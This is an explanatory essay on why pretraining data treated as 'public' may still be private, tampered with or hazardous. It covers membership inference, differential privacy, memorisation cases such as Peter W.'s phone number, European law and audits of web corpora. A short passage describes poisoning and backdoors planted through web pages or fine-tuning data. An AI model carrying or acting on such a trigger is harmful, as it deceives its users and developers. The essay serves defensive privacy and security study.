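# The trust assumption behind splitting training data into public and private

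## Two stages of training, and where each protection applies

Developers usually train large language and image models in two stages. The first, pretraining, is by far the larger, and uses an enormous collection of text or images, mostly from the web. A language model learns to predict the next word, and the result is a base model with a broad command of language that isn't specialized for any task. In the second stage, fine-tuning, someone (often not the original developer) trains the base model further on a much smaller dataset for one use. Various techniques aim to stop a model leaking its training data, make it forget records, or keep sabotage and dangerous material out of it. Many of them start at fine-tuning and treat the pretraining data as "public", roughly meaning that it needs no protection.

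In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) give the example of a company that wants a model to handle chat messages well and has its customers' messages to train on. The content of those messages is sensitive, but their general form, meaning their syntax and grammar, is not. A base model that someone else pretrained on web text has already learned the general form, so the company fine-tunes one on its customers' messages. The finished model has then been trained on both web documents that the company has probably never looked at and messages that it holds itself.

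### What a trained model can reveal

The obvious risk is that the model repeats a customer's message to a stranger. In the strict sense, memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce specific training examples. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more broadly, for any case where a model's weights contain enough information to infer things about individual training examples. The broader sense matters because a model can reveal that a record was in its training data without reproducing it.

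A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which it was. The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the example, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so the attacker answers "member" when the loss is low.

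The true positive rate of such an attack is the share of members it correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Two attacks can have the same average accuracy but differ in the harm they do. Suppose one identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Only the first harms anybody. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The simple loss attack had 60% accuracy against their image classifier but found no members at that false positive rate. Their own attack trains extra models with and without the example and checks which group the target model's loss resembles. It succeeds about ten times as often as earlier attacks at low false positive rates, so a model that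 looked safe under the older tests may not be.

### Differential privacy

Resisting today's attacks says little about next year's. Differential privacy (DP) takes a different route and bounds what any attack could achieve, whatever else the attacker knows. The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, $D$ and $D'$, which are identical except that one contains a single extra record. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $S$ be any set of models that it might produce. As Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state it, $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every $S$,

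$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\delta$ is zero, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, and it should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the worst case each record has a probability δ of exposure, so with a larger δ, some records would be expected to be exposed. Together, ε and δ are called the privacy budget.

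The definition implies a bound on membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models on which the attacker would answer "member" for a given record. The true positive rate is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, plus δ. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 caps the true positive rate at roughly 0.27%. At ε = 8 the bound is 298%, which doesn't limit the true positive rate because no rate can exceed 100%.

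Training at ε = 8 still gives some protection. Berrada and colleagues calculate that, under the usual training algorithm at ε = 8, an attacker who has to pick the real training member out of 18 equally likely candidates can be right at most half the time. The figure of 2,981 describes the worst outcome that training could produce, and the algorithm's noise very rarely produces an outcome that bad. Researchers can therefore describe the same budget differently. Ponomareva and colleagues call a budget of 1 or less strong and anything up to 10 "reasonable", while Tramèr and colleagues call ε = 8 fairly weak.

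A budget also means little unless one knows the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. If the company protects single messages, a customer who sent twenty of them gets much weaker protection than advertised. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that a guarantee of ε = 2 per example, with at most twenty examples per person, implies only ε = 40 per person. They recommend methods that protect all of a person's data from the start, or a tighter cap on each person's contribution.

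Repeated use of the same data adds to the privacy loss (composition). Nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the private data (post-processing).

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly measures how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The vector of those measurements is the gradient. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues set out in 2016 and remains the standard method, modifies the gradient before using it to update the parameters.

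1. Clip. Draw a random group of examples and compute a separate gradient $g$ for each. If the length of $g$ exceeds a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to $C$ by replacing it with $g / \max(1, \|g\|/C)$. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
2. Sum the clipped gradients.
3. Add noise. Draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$ for every parameter, add it to the sum, and divide by the expected group size.
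4. Update the parameters with the result, as in ordinary training.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most $C$, however unusual the example is. The noise is proportional to $C$, which makes a change of that size hard to detect. Both steps are needed because an unclipped example could change the sum by too much for the noise to obscure, and even a small change would be visible if no noise were added.

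Every step uses some of the budget. For $T$ steps with groups of size $B$ from $N$ examples, ε grows roughly in proportion to $B\sqrt{T}/(\sigma N)$, so a larger dataset gives a smaller ε when the other values are fixed. Abadi and colleagues also contributed a tighter way to calculate the total. For one setting with 10,000 steps, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their method gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training.

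Their algorithm starts from random parameters, but the proof works for any starting point that does not depend on the private data, including a base model pretrained on web text. The division between the two stages depends on this. When training starts from such a model, both neighbouring datasets in the definition are sets of customer messages, and the base model is the same for both.

### Why pretraining ended up outside the guarantee

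Researchers left pretraining unprotected mainly because DP training from scratch worked badly, not because they had looked at web data and judged it safe.

Much of the problem comes from the noise, which DP-SGD adds to every parameter. The total amount therefore grows with the size of the model, and the privacy budget limits the number of training steps over which it can average out. DP training also needs much more data than ordinary training. *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models*, a survey on the site DifferentialPrivacy.org, points out that this applies even to learning generic features, such as the syntax of a sentence or the edges in a picture. DP training is also slower, because clipping each example separately interferes with the shortcuts that make graphics chips fast, as Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) explain in *Advancing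 Differential Privacy*. The slowdown is manageable, since Ponomareva and colleagues cite implementations that run only about 1.5 times slower than ordinary training, but the loss of accuracy was harder to reduce through engineering.

The loss was large on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. According to figures Tramèr and colleagues collected, the best DP model trained on ImageNet alone reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while the best non-private model trained on the same data reached at least 86.7%. Berrada and colleagues instead pretrained without privacy on 4 billion web images and used DP only for fine-tuning on ImageNet. They reached 86.8% at ε = 1, a far stricter privacy budget. At ε = 8 they reached 88.5%, 1.4 percentage points below the same pretrained model fine-tuned without DP.

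Results on text were similar. Ponomareva and colleagues report that pretraining with DP reduced the performance of two language models, BERT by 14% and T5 by 34% in relative terms, at privacy budgets between 5 and 7. T5 recovered after ordinary fine-tuning for a task. DP fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a publicly pretrained model, lowered performance by around 3% at a similar budget.

I would not read the jump from 39% to 86.8% as progress in private learning as such.

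The 86.8% accuracy is largely due to how closely the 4 billion pretraining images resemble ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues note that another web-trained model scored 85.7% on ImageNet without training on any ImageNet examples, so there was little left for the model to learn in the private stage. Private data that looks nothing like web data is a fairer test, and researchers usually choose medical images. Berrada and colleagues did well on chest X-rays, but they had no model trained from scratch to compare with, so they could not tell how much the pretraining had helped.

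Later comparisons include that baseline and show a real but uneven benefit. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) scored models on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On retinal scans at ε = 8, the best model without public data scored 67.4 and one pretrained on ImageNet scored 80.8. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, however, a simple classifier did better with hand-designed image features than with features from pretrained models. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found a clearer gain on five chest X-ray datasets at ε ≤ 1. Randomly initialized models scored between 50 and 53, while those pretrained on ImageNet scored between 59 and 75.

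Training from scratch with DP still greatly reduces accuracy. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) compares several DP methods on ImageNet under one fixed recipe, and at ε = 8 the best reaches 27.3% accuracy, compared with 24.6% for DP-SGD. Public pretraining followed by DP fine-tuning is also still used. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) applies it to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tests VaultGemma, one of the few models pretrained with DP.

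### Unlearning, poisoning and filtering

Like privacy protection, unlearning tends to begin after pretraining. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data, the forget set, had never been in its training. If a customer asks the company to delete her messages, the sure method is to retrain without them, but unlearning methods try to use less computation. Some, known as certified removal, come with a proof. DP provides a little unlearning automatically because no single record has much influence on the model, but *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models* notes that purpose-built methods can usually remove more.

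In a poisoning attack, someone adds examples to the training data to change how the model behaves. The change may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A customer could try to poison the model through the messages, and anyone who can publish a web page could try to do so through the pretraining data.

Filtering removes unwanted material, such as instructions that could help someone build a weapon. Developers can filter the corpus before pretraining, or they can instead filter the fine-tuning data or the finished model's answers. The company in the example has only the last two options, because it starts with a base model that is already pretrained.

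### The public-data assumption

Starting protection at the second stage, after pretraining, makes sense only under the public-data assumption, which holds that pretraining data is non-sensitive, untampered and harmless. Under this assumption, the company's protections apply as follows.

| Protection | What it covers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| DP fine-tuning | The customers' messages | The web text contains nothing that needs privacy |
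| Unlearning | Messages that a customer wants deleted | The base model never learned the same information from the web |
| Checks for poisoning | Incoming messages, before fine-tuning | Nobody planted documents in the web text or altered the base model |
| Safety filtering | The messages and the finished model's answers | The base model holds no hazardous knowledge that could get past the filter |

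## What it means to call training data public

In everyday use, a public web page is one that anyone can read. The public-data assumption adds claims about privacy, tampering and danger. Someone who calls a corpus "public" may mean any or all of these, and people can easily confirm that the data is accessible and then rely on the other claims without checking them.

### Four separate claims

Accessible data can fail each of the other tests. If a thief posts a patient's medical file online, anyone can obtain it, but it is as sensitive as before. Tampering depends on who can write the data, while accessibility concerns only who can read it. Anyone can publish on the web, so a corpus collected from all over it includes pages from people who want to influence the model. Accessible data can also be dangerous. Tramèr and colleagues note that the makers of LAION-5B, an open dataset of web images,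 took it down because it had indexed child sexual abuse material. Working instructions for a weapon are also no safer to learn because they come from an open website.

A firm's locked archive of old weather readings may contain no private information, no planted records and nothing harmful for a model to learn, even though the public can't access it. Each of these properties needs its own evidence, and a working download link shows only that data is accessible.

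| Claim | What one would need to know to check it |
|---|---|
| Anyone can obtain the data | Whether its holder offers copies, and to whom |
| Its use harms nobody's privacy | Whom the data is about, how it came to be online, and what the model will pass on |
| Nobody has tampered with it | Who could change the pages before collection, or the files afterwards |
| Nothing in it is dangerous to learn | What a model could do with the contents, including by combining them |

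### From accessible to unprotected

The argument that data needs no privacy protection because anyone can obtain it relies on several unstated premises. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. The pretraining data is publicly accessible.
2. The people it concerns know that it is accessible and chose to make it so.
3. People who make information accessible accept every later use of it, including training.
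4. A model that repeats accessible information does no harm beyond what publication already did.
5. So the pretraining data needs no privacy protection.

One argument is that people consented to whatever followed when they chose to publish. The other is that the model makes nothing worse, whatever people wanted. Either would be enough if it were sound, so a critic has to refute both or show that the data was not accessible in the first place.

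### A public dataset that nobody could download

Some of the best-known results in private image classification used "public" data that the public could not access, even though accessibility is what the word means. Google collected and labelled the 4 billion web images in JFT but did not release them, while any researcher may download ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues describe two papers that used JFT as the public data for pretraining and ImageNet as the private data for DP fine-tuning, so the "private" dataset was easier to obtain than the "public" one. Berrada and colleagues also pretrained on JFT for their ImageNet result. Calling JFT public is so habitual that Tramèr and colleagues do it themselves later in their paper, where they list it among "large-scale public datasets".

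Researchers have also treated ImageNet as both public and private. Those who fine-tune on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, often use ImageNet as their public pretraining data, while those who pretrain on JFT use ImageNet as their private data. Soham De and co-authors did both in a single 2022 paper.

In these experiments, "public" means the dataset that the researchers train on without DP. This convention does little harm when the aim is to compare algorithms. De and co-authors were testing a method, and they removed near-copies of ImageNet pictures from JFT. The convention becomes a problem when a company reads "public pretraining" in such a paper as a finding about the data. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining*, Kamath made the related point that the data researchers treat as public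 sometimes comes from proprietary or undisclosed sources. Outsiders cannot check any of the four claims for a corpus they cannot see.

### People who did not choose to publish

Web text was usually accessible when someone collected it, but the consent argument also assumes that the people concerned knew what was online and put it there on purpose.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. One of those pages contained a transcript of several thousand chat-room messages in which a handful of people discussed sensitive political and social topics. Tramèr and colleagues think it likely that the participants did not know that anyone was recording them or that the log would appear online. OpenAI's collection method could not distinguish this page from an essay that its author wanted everyone to read.

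Similarly, many surveillance cameras have so little security that anyone can watch their live feeds over the internet, while the people who walk past assume that only security staff can. Tramèr and colleagues do not report that anyone trained a model on such footage, so the example shows only that footage can be publicly accessible without the people in it knowing.

In their third example, a programmer reportedly uploaded the details of a cryptocurrency wallet to a public code repository by mistake. Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public repositories, memorised the wallet's private key, and another user was able to withdraw the funds. Tramèr and colleagues rely on a press report here, so this is the least certain of their cases. If it happened as described, the owner published the key personally, but surely not on purpose.

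Even when someone publishes text deliberately, it may contain another person's private information. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron gave a colleague his wife's social security number to set up insurance. The email is now part of a well-known research corpus, though his wife did not work for Enron and had no say in what he sent. Brown and colleagues conclude that individuals cannot give informed consent to the training of language models, partly because other people's writing contains so much of their private information and partly because researchers are still working out what the risks are. Even if it were practical to ask every author for permission, that would not secure the consent of the people they write about.

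### Peter W.'s phone number

In the best-known case, the person whose data the model reveals did choose to publish it. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with differential privacy (DP), at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², and promises its users that the model preserves privacy. A man called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his own phone number. The model completes it correctly and adds his fax number, physical address and email address. When he complains, the company replies that it kept its promise, because the DP guarantee covers the messages used for fine-tuning and his number came from somewhere else.

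The company is invented, but Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 does complete his number. He had voluntarily posted it several years earlier, alongside some technical documents in a report to the government. He presumably did so to let readers of the report reach him, and it is hard to see how that commits him to having a chatbot recite his address to strangers.

The consent argument could rest on a weaker premise, that people accept the uses they could have foreseen. This is more plausible, and it may be roughly right for someone who writes a public blog post in 2026. But it doesn't help with Peter W., or with the large amount of older text posted before anyone trained chatbots on the web. It also makes the word "public" much less convenient, because a developer would need to know when and where each page appeared and what its author could have expected.

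### Contextual integrity

The main theory of why accessible data can still be private is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the norms of the setting it came from, not on whether it is secret. Brown and colleagues list five features that describe any such movement: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender passes it on. If any of these changes, people's expectation of privacy may change too.

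Peter W.'s case fits the scheme well.

| Feature | Peter W.'s report | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Peter W. | Peter W. |
| Sender | Peter W. | The company, through its model |
| Recipient | Officials and other readers of the report | Anyone who types his name |
| Type of information | Contact details | Contact details |
| Transmission principle | For use in connection with the report | None |

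Three of the five features change between the columns, but the information stays the same, so a test of accessibility alone detects no problem.

Brown and colleagues apply the theory to language models in general. They place text on a spectrum from Wikipedia to a person's search history, with much of the web in between. One of their examples is close to Peter W.'s. A developer lists a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can see them but they are meant for a specific use, as contact information. They also argue that information can remain sensitive even when many people have it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for over a year before publishing, and kept the material confidential. This suggests that protecting only the facts that appear rarely in a corpus may not be enough.

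A developer also can't simply filter out whatever is out of place, because the evidence is often missing from the text. In another example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob that she is divorcing, and Bob asks who will have custody of the children. His question reveals the divorce without mentioning it. To recognise the question as private, a filter would need information about when people ask about custody, and probably about Alice as well. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training language models only on text that its authors explicitly intended for fully public use.

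The theory convincingly explains what the four cases have in common and why people object to some uses of a web page and not others, but it has three weaknesses as a rule for building a corpus.

We can use contextual integrity to identify what has changed, but whether the change is acceptable depends on norms, and the norms for AI training are new and disputed. People may come to expect that anything they post will be used to train a model, just as they came to expect that search engines would index it.

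It is also unclear whether training on the text breaks the norm or only revealing it does. Brown and colleagues hold that training a publicly available model on text that was not meant to be that public violates its authors' expectations. Elsewhere they describe the goal as a guarantee that a user's data never appears, and that nobody can infer it, outside its intended context. If a model learned English grammar from Peter W.'s report and retained nothing about him, training it would violate the first standard but probably not the second. A technical limit on memorisation could therefore satisfy the second standard but would not help meet the first.

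Finally, the recommendation would exclude most of the data developers currently use. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the value of pretraining seems to come mostly from the quantity of uncurated data, and they leave open whether a model trained only on curated or consented text could be as useful.

The recommendation also addresses only privacy. A test of whether the author intended fully public use would admit a document that a saboteur planted for crawlers to find, because the saboteur wants it to reach as many models as possible. It would also admit a weapons manual posted by someone eager to share it.

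### Whether the publisher did the harm

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that training on public data does no further harm. The person who posted the chat log exposed its participants, and anyone with a browser could read it before GPT-2 existed. The programmer who uploaded the wallet key had already lost control of it. On this view, publication breached their privacy, and the model is not to blame. Protecting the training data afterwards would be expensive and would protect nobody, since the page is still online.

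Tramèr and colleagues reject this objection. They reply that models can amplify a leak by carrying information into much broader contexts, including new applications that other developers build on the same base model. They compare this with doxing, in which someone collects a person's scattered details and posts them in an easily accessible form. Doxing does harm even when every detail was already available. They add that this is a moral argument about the trainer's share of the blame, and that legal liability may differ from place to place.

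The objection is right about part of the blame, but it is weaker as a reason to leave the data unprotected, because a model can make things worse even when whoever published the chat log is mainly at fault. How much worse depends on the case. A search engine might well have found Peter W.'s number, so GPT-2 probably added little for a determined searcher. In the wallet case, if the press report is accurate, the model's output let another person take the money, though a thief scanning repositories might eventually have found the key anyway.

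Two kinds of added harm, persistence and linkage, are harder to dismiss. A website can take down a page, and a search engine can stop linking to it, but neither step removes anything from a model that has already trained on the page. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that models could connect posts that a person made under different pseudonyms, or find every online image that matches a given photograph. In such a case, no single publisher caused the harm, because no single page contained the connection. The claim that a model adds no harm beyond that of publication is therefore false as a general rule, even if it holds for many individual facts.

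The reply also has limits, because doxing is deliberate and aimed at a particular person, while a developer who scrapes the web usually has no interest in Peter W. Tramèr and colleagues show that amplification is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens or how much damage it does. Their cases justify treating web data as potentially sensitive, but don't establish how much accuracy or money a developer should give up to protect it.

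Calling the finished model "privacy-preserving" creates a separate problem, which would remain even if the publisher deserved all the blame. Peter W. reads the company's promise, sees his address on the screen and has good reason to feel misled. Tramèr and colleagues fear that such episodes could erode trust in DP itself, even where it covers all the data, as in the US census. They doubt that better explanations from companies would solve this, because people already struggle to understand DP with one dataset, and adding a second, unprotected tier makes it harder. The loss of trust is a prediction, since they offer no evidence that it has happened yet, but the confusion they describe is plausible.

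### Public personal data in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not it is on the open web. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives the view of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, on AI training. Developers who train on personal data need a legal basis, and private companies usually claim a "legitimate interest". To rely on it, they must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The factors in this last step, the balancing test, include whether the data was publicly available and whether those people actually know it is online.

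The EDPB applied this to scraping in a July 2026 draft for public consultation, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It rejects the consent argument. People do not consent to scraping for a specific purpose by putting their data on an open web page, and a website does not consent on their behalf by failing to block crawlers. Accessibility still matters because people who make data visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to process it, though less so if the site forbids scraping. In one of the Board's examples, a developer that uses only text people have manifestly made public, limits memorisation and lets them exercise their rights would generally pass the balancing test. In another, a company that gathers publicly available voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no precautions against misuse would fail.

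Using Peter W.'s number would be easier to justify by these standards than using the chat log, whose participants probably did not know it was online. The log may also fall under a stricter GDPR rule, which prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. The Board would allow some leeway for sensitive data that a scraper picks up incidentally, provided the developer tries to exclude it beforehand, deletes it when found and prevents the model from revealing it.

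The 2024 opinion also affects companies that download a base model and never see its training data. The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a model does retain personal data, regulators should consider whether the company deploying it appropriately checked that the developer trained it lawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks of the deployment. A company that adapts someone else's model may therefore have legal reasons to ask about pretraining, however well it protects its own customers' messages.

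These rules may soon loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws, including a clause to allow AI training based on legitimate interest. Member states opposed the clause in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but had changed course by 21 October, when they agreed the negotiating position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a new Article 88bis would expressly let developers rely on legitimate interest, without consent, when they process personal data to build or run AI systems. Many developers already do this, though its legal basis is disputed.

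Opinions differ on how much this would change. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. But White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that member states clarified the legal ground and the need for appropriate safeguards, and kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. On noyb's reading, the clause would cover old private chats as readily as open web pages, so whether data is publicly accessible would matter less in law than it does now. Either way, a legal basis would let a developer train on Peter W.'s phone number but would not make the model less likely to repeat it. The clause is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it would negotiate with the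 Council and the Commission.

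## Personal and secret material found in pretraining corpora

Several groups have searched large pretraining corpora for personal, secret or illegal material, and each found some. They could examine only corpora that outsiders can download, which excludes the training data of most commercial models. The results are still relevant to those models because many developers start from the same source, Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Finding out whether a trained model will repeat this material requires separate tests.

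### Personal documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion links to web images, with captions, for training image models. Before releasing it in 2023, its curators filtered out sexual and toxic content and ran a face detector, so that the download script blurs every detected face by default. They also warned that sensitive data very likely remained. In April 2025, Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried to download a random 0.1% of CommonPool (12.8 million entries) for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), but about a fifth of the links no longer worked.

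Hong and colleagues ran Presidio, Microsoft's detector for personal information, on the captions and on any text visible in the pictures. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions, but many of its detections were wrong, such as random strings of digits labelled as identity or account numbers. The researchers therefore counted only what they had confirmed by looking. They found credit cards with full names and security codes, driving licences, passports, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed whose caption gave the child's name and condition.

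The researchers counted CVs most carefully. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, 805 of which showed a legible CV that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found a profile or news article about someone with the same name and at least three other matching details. From those 168, they estimate that the whole corpus contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs. Two thirds of the 168 gave a physical address, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the contact details of the applicant's references. Twenty were duplicates on image-hosting sites, so deleting the original would not have removed them.

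Face blurring could do little to protect this personal information, since a CV with a blurred photograph still shows the address. It also does not remove the camera's metadata, which the download tool extracts and saves. In a subsample of 5,000 images with location tags, 28.6% included precise coordinates.

### From 854 faces to 109 million

The blurring also missed faces. To find out how many, Hong and colleagues took 100,000 random images and ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where the curators' detector had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found 854 with real human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 with no face at all. Scaling up to the full corpus gives

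$$\frac{854}{100{,}000} \times 12.8\text{ billion} \approx 109\text{ million images.}$$

A different random sample would have given a slightly different number. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is 0.029 percentage points, or about 3.7 million images in the full corpus. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 102 to 117 million. Hong and colleagues report a wider interval, 100 to 119 million, because they were making several estimates at once.

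The interval accounts only for sampling error. It leaves out faces that both detectors missed, so the true number is probably higher. But most of the missed faces occupied less than 400 square pixels (20 by 20), too few to identify many people from the face alone. The curators' detector reported faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it failed on only a few percent of the pictures with people in them, though in a corpus this large that is 100 million pictures.

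### Working keys in Common Crawl

Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, searched the 2.67 billion pages in the December 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl for passwords and API keys (strings that let a program use an online account). *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports 11,908 secrets that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

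The scanner tried each candidate with the service it belonged to and counted it only if the login succeeded. This removes nearly all false positives, but it also excludes keys that their owners had already cancelled and kinds of secrets the scanner can't test. The title overstates one point, because Leon's team counted secrets in Common Crawl, the raw material that developers start with. They could not see the text that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, kept after its own filtering.

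The danger from these keys has also shrunk, since Truffle Security worked with the affected services to cancel several thousand of them. A model that memorised a cancelled key would now reveal a useless string, but there is no similar way to make a memorised date of birth or medical history useless.

### What privacy filters miss in text

Developers usually clean a web crawl before training on it, but their privacy filters tend to be narrow. FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus of about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, masks email addresses and public IP addresses. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model that uses the corpus, names and phone numbers may remain, and people who find their own details can fill in a removal form.

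Some developers do no further de-identification before training on public web text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) applies the public-data assumption to medical details. It describes pretraining a medical text model on FineWeb-2 and two other web corpora without de-identifying the raw text. The paper acknowledges that the pages may include health information about identifiable people, but notes that all of it was already publicly accessible.

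Filters for corpora of this size mostly rely on pattern matching, because trained models are too slow to run on trillions of words. Patterns work well when the information has a distinctive format. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote improved patterns and ran them on the Pile, an older open corpus of 383 billion tokens. They checked 250 detections of each type by hand and adjusted the totals by the share that were correct.

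| Type | Detections in the Pile | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 |
| The same with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 |

Phone numbers are harder to recognise than email addresses because other numbers can have the same format. For example, 2147483647, a common constant in computer code, has ten digits and begins with a Dallas area code. Deleting everything in the third row would remove about a million harmless numbers along with 278,000 real phone numbers. Subramani and colleagues measured how often detections were correct but not how many real items the patterns missed, so the corpus may contain more than the last column suggests.

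Trained detectors do better, but still not well. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) compared several on a benchmark with 82 types of personal information, using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most of the personal text and flags little else. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.325 as supplied and 0.513 with a tuned threshold, while a model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.785. Part of that gap is probably due to differing definitions of what counts as personal, since a fine-tuned detector can learn the benchmark's definitions.

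Tyagi and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also propose a different kind of filter, which scores each stretch of text by how unlikely it is under a publicly available reference model and excludes the least likely stretches from the training loss. They fine-tuned a model on code in which they had planted private values, each in 100 training examples, and then gave it the first three quarters of a value. An attacker could approximately recover 66.3% of the values without the filter, and 2.3% with the filter at its strongest setting. The filter can also reduce how much the model imitates a programmer's habits, such as unnecessary brackets, which might identify the author and which ordinary privacy filters aren't designed to catch.

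However, the filter itself relies on the public-data assumption, because by design it treats whatever the reference model has already learned as not private. That makes sense for a new password, but an email address that appears in public datasets could pass through, and so could Peter W.'s phone number.

### Lists of known images and LAION-5B

The images that led to the withdrawal of LAION-5B had passed through filters as well. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of the dataset for child sexual abuse material with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces an image to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This let Thiel's team at Stanford search without viewing the material. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected instances, many of which outside organisations confirmed. From the same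 investigation, LAION (2024) cites a narrower count of 1,008 links that still worked and led to confirmed or likely abuse material.

In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links that matched either 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations or others from Thiel. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only material that those organisations already knew about. LAION used exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone crops or re-saves a file, so it could have missed altered copies. Thiel had also searched for similar images and used classifiers, and these methods found new images that outside parties then verified.

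A stricter classifier threshold can catch some abuse images that aren't on lists of known material. Nearly all the images that matched known abuse material scored above 0.99 on an automated measure of unsafe content that runs from 0 to 1, yet the original dataset included them. The less restrictive version of Re-LAION-5B omits entries that score above 0.95 if their text also contains suspicious keywords. This removes about 65 million entries, the vast majority of which match no known abuse image. LAION evidently thought this loss was acceptable, and it is small for a dataset of 5.8 billion entries.

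Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. When the new version came out, Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML took down an older version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, that same week. Whether a model memorised particular abuse images has to be tested directly, because it could also produce such images by combining what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children.

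### Measuring extraction

Most direct tests use text. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. The model usually generates its most likely token at each step, so the result is yes or no.

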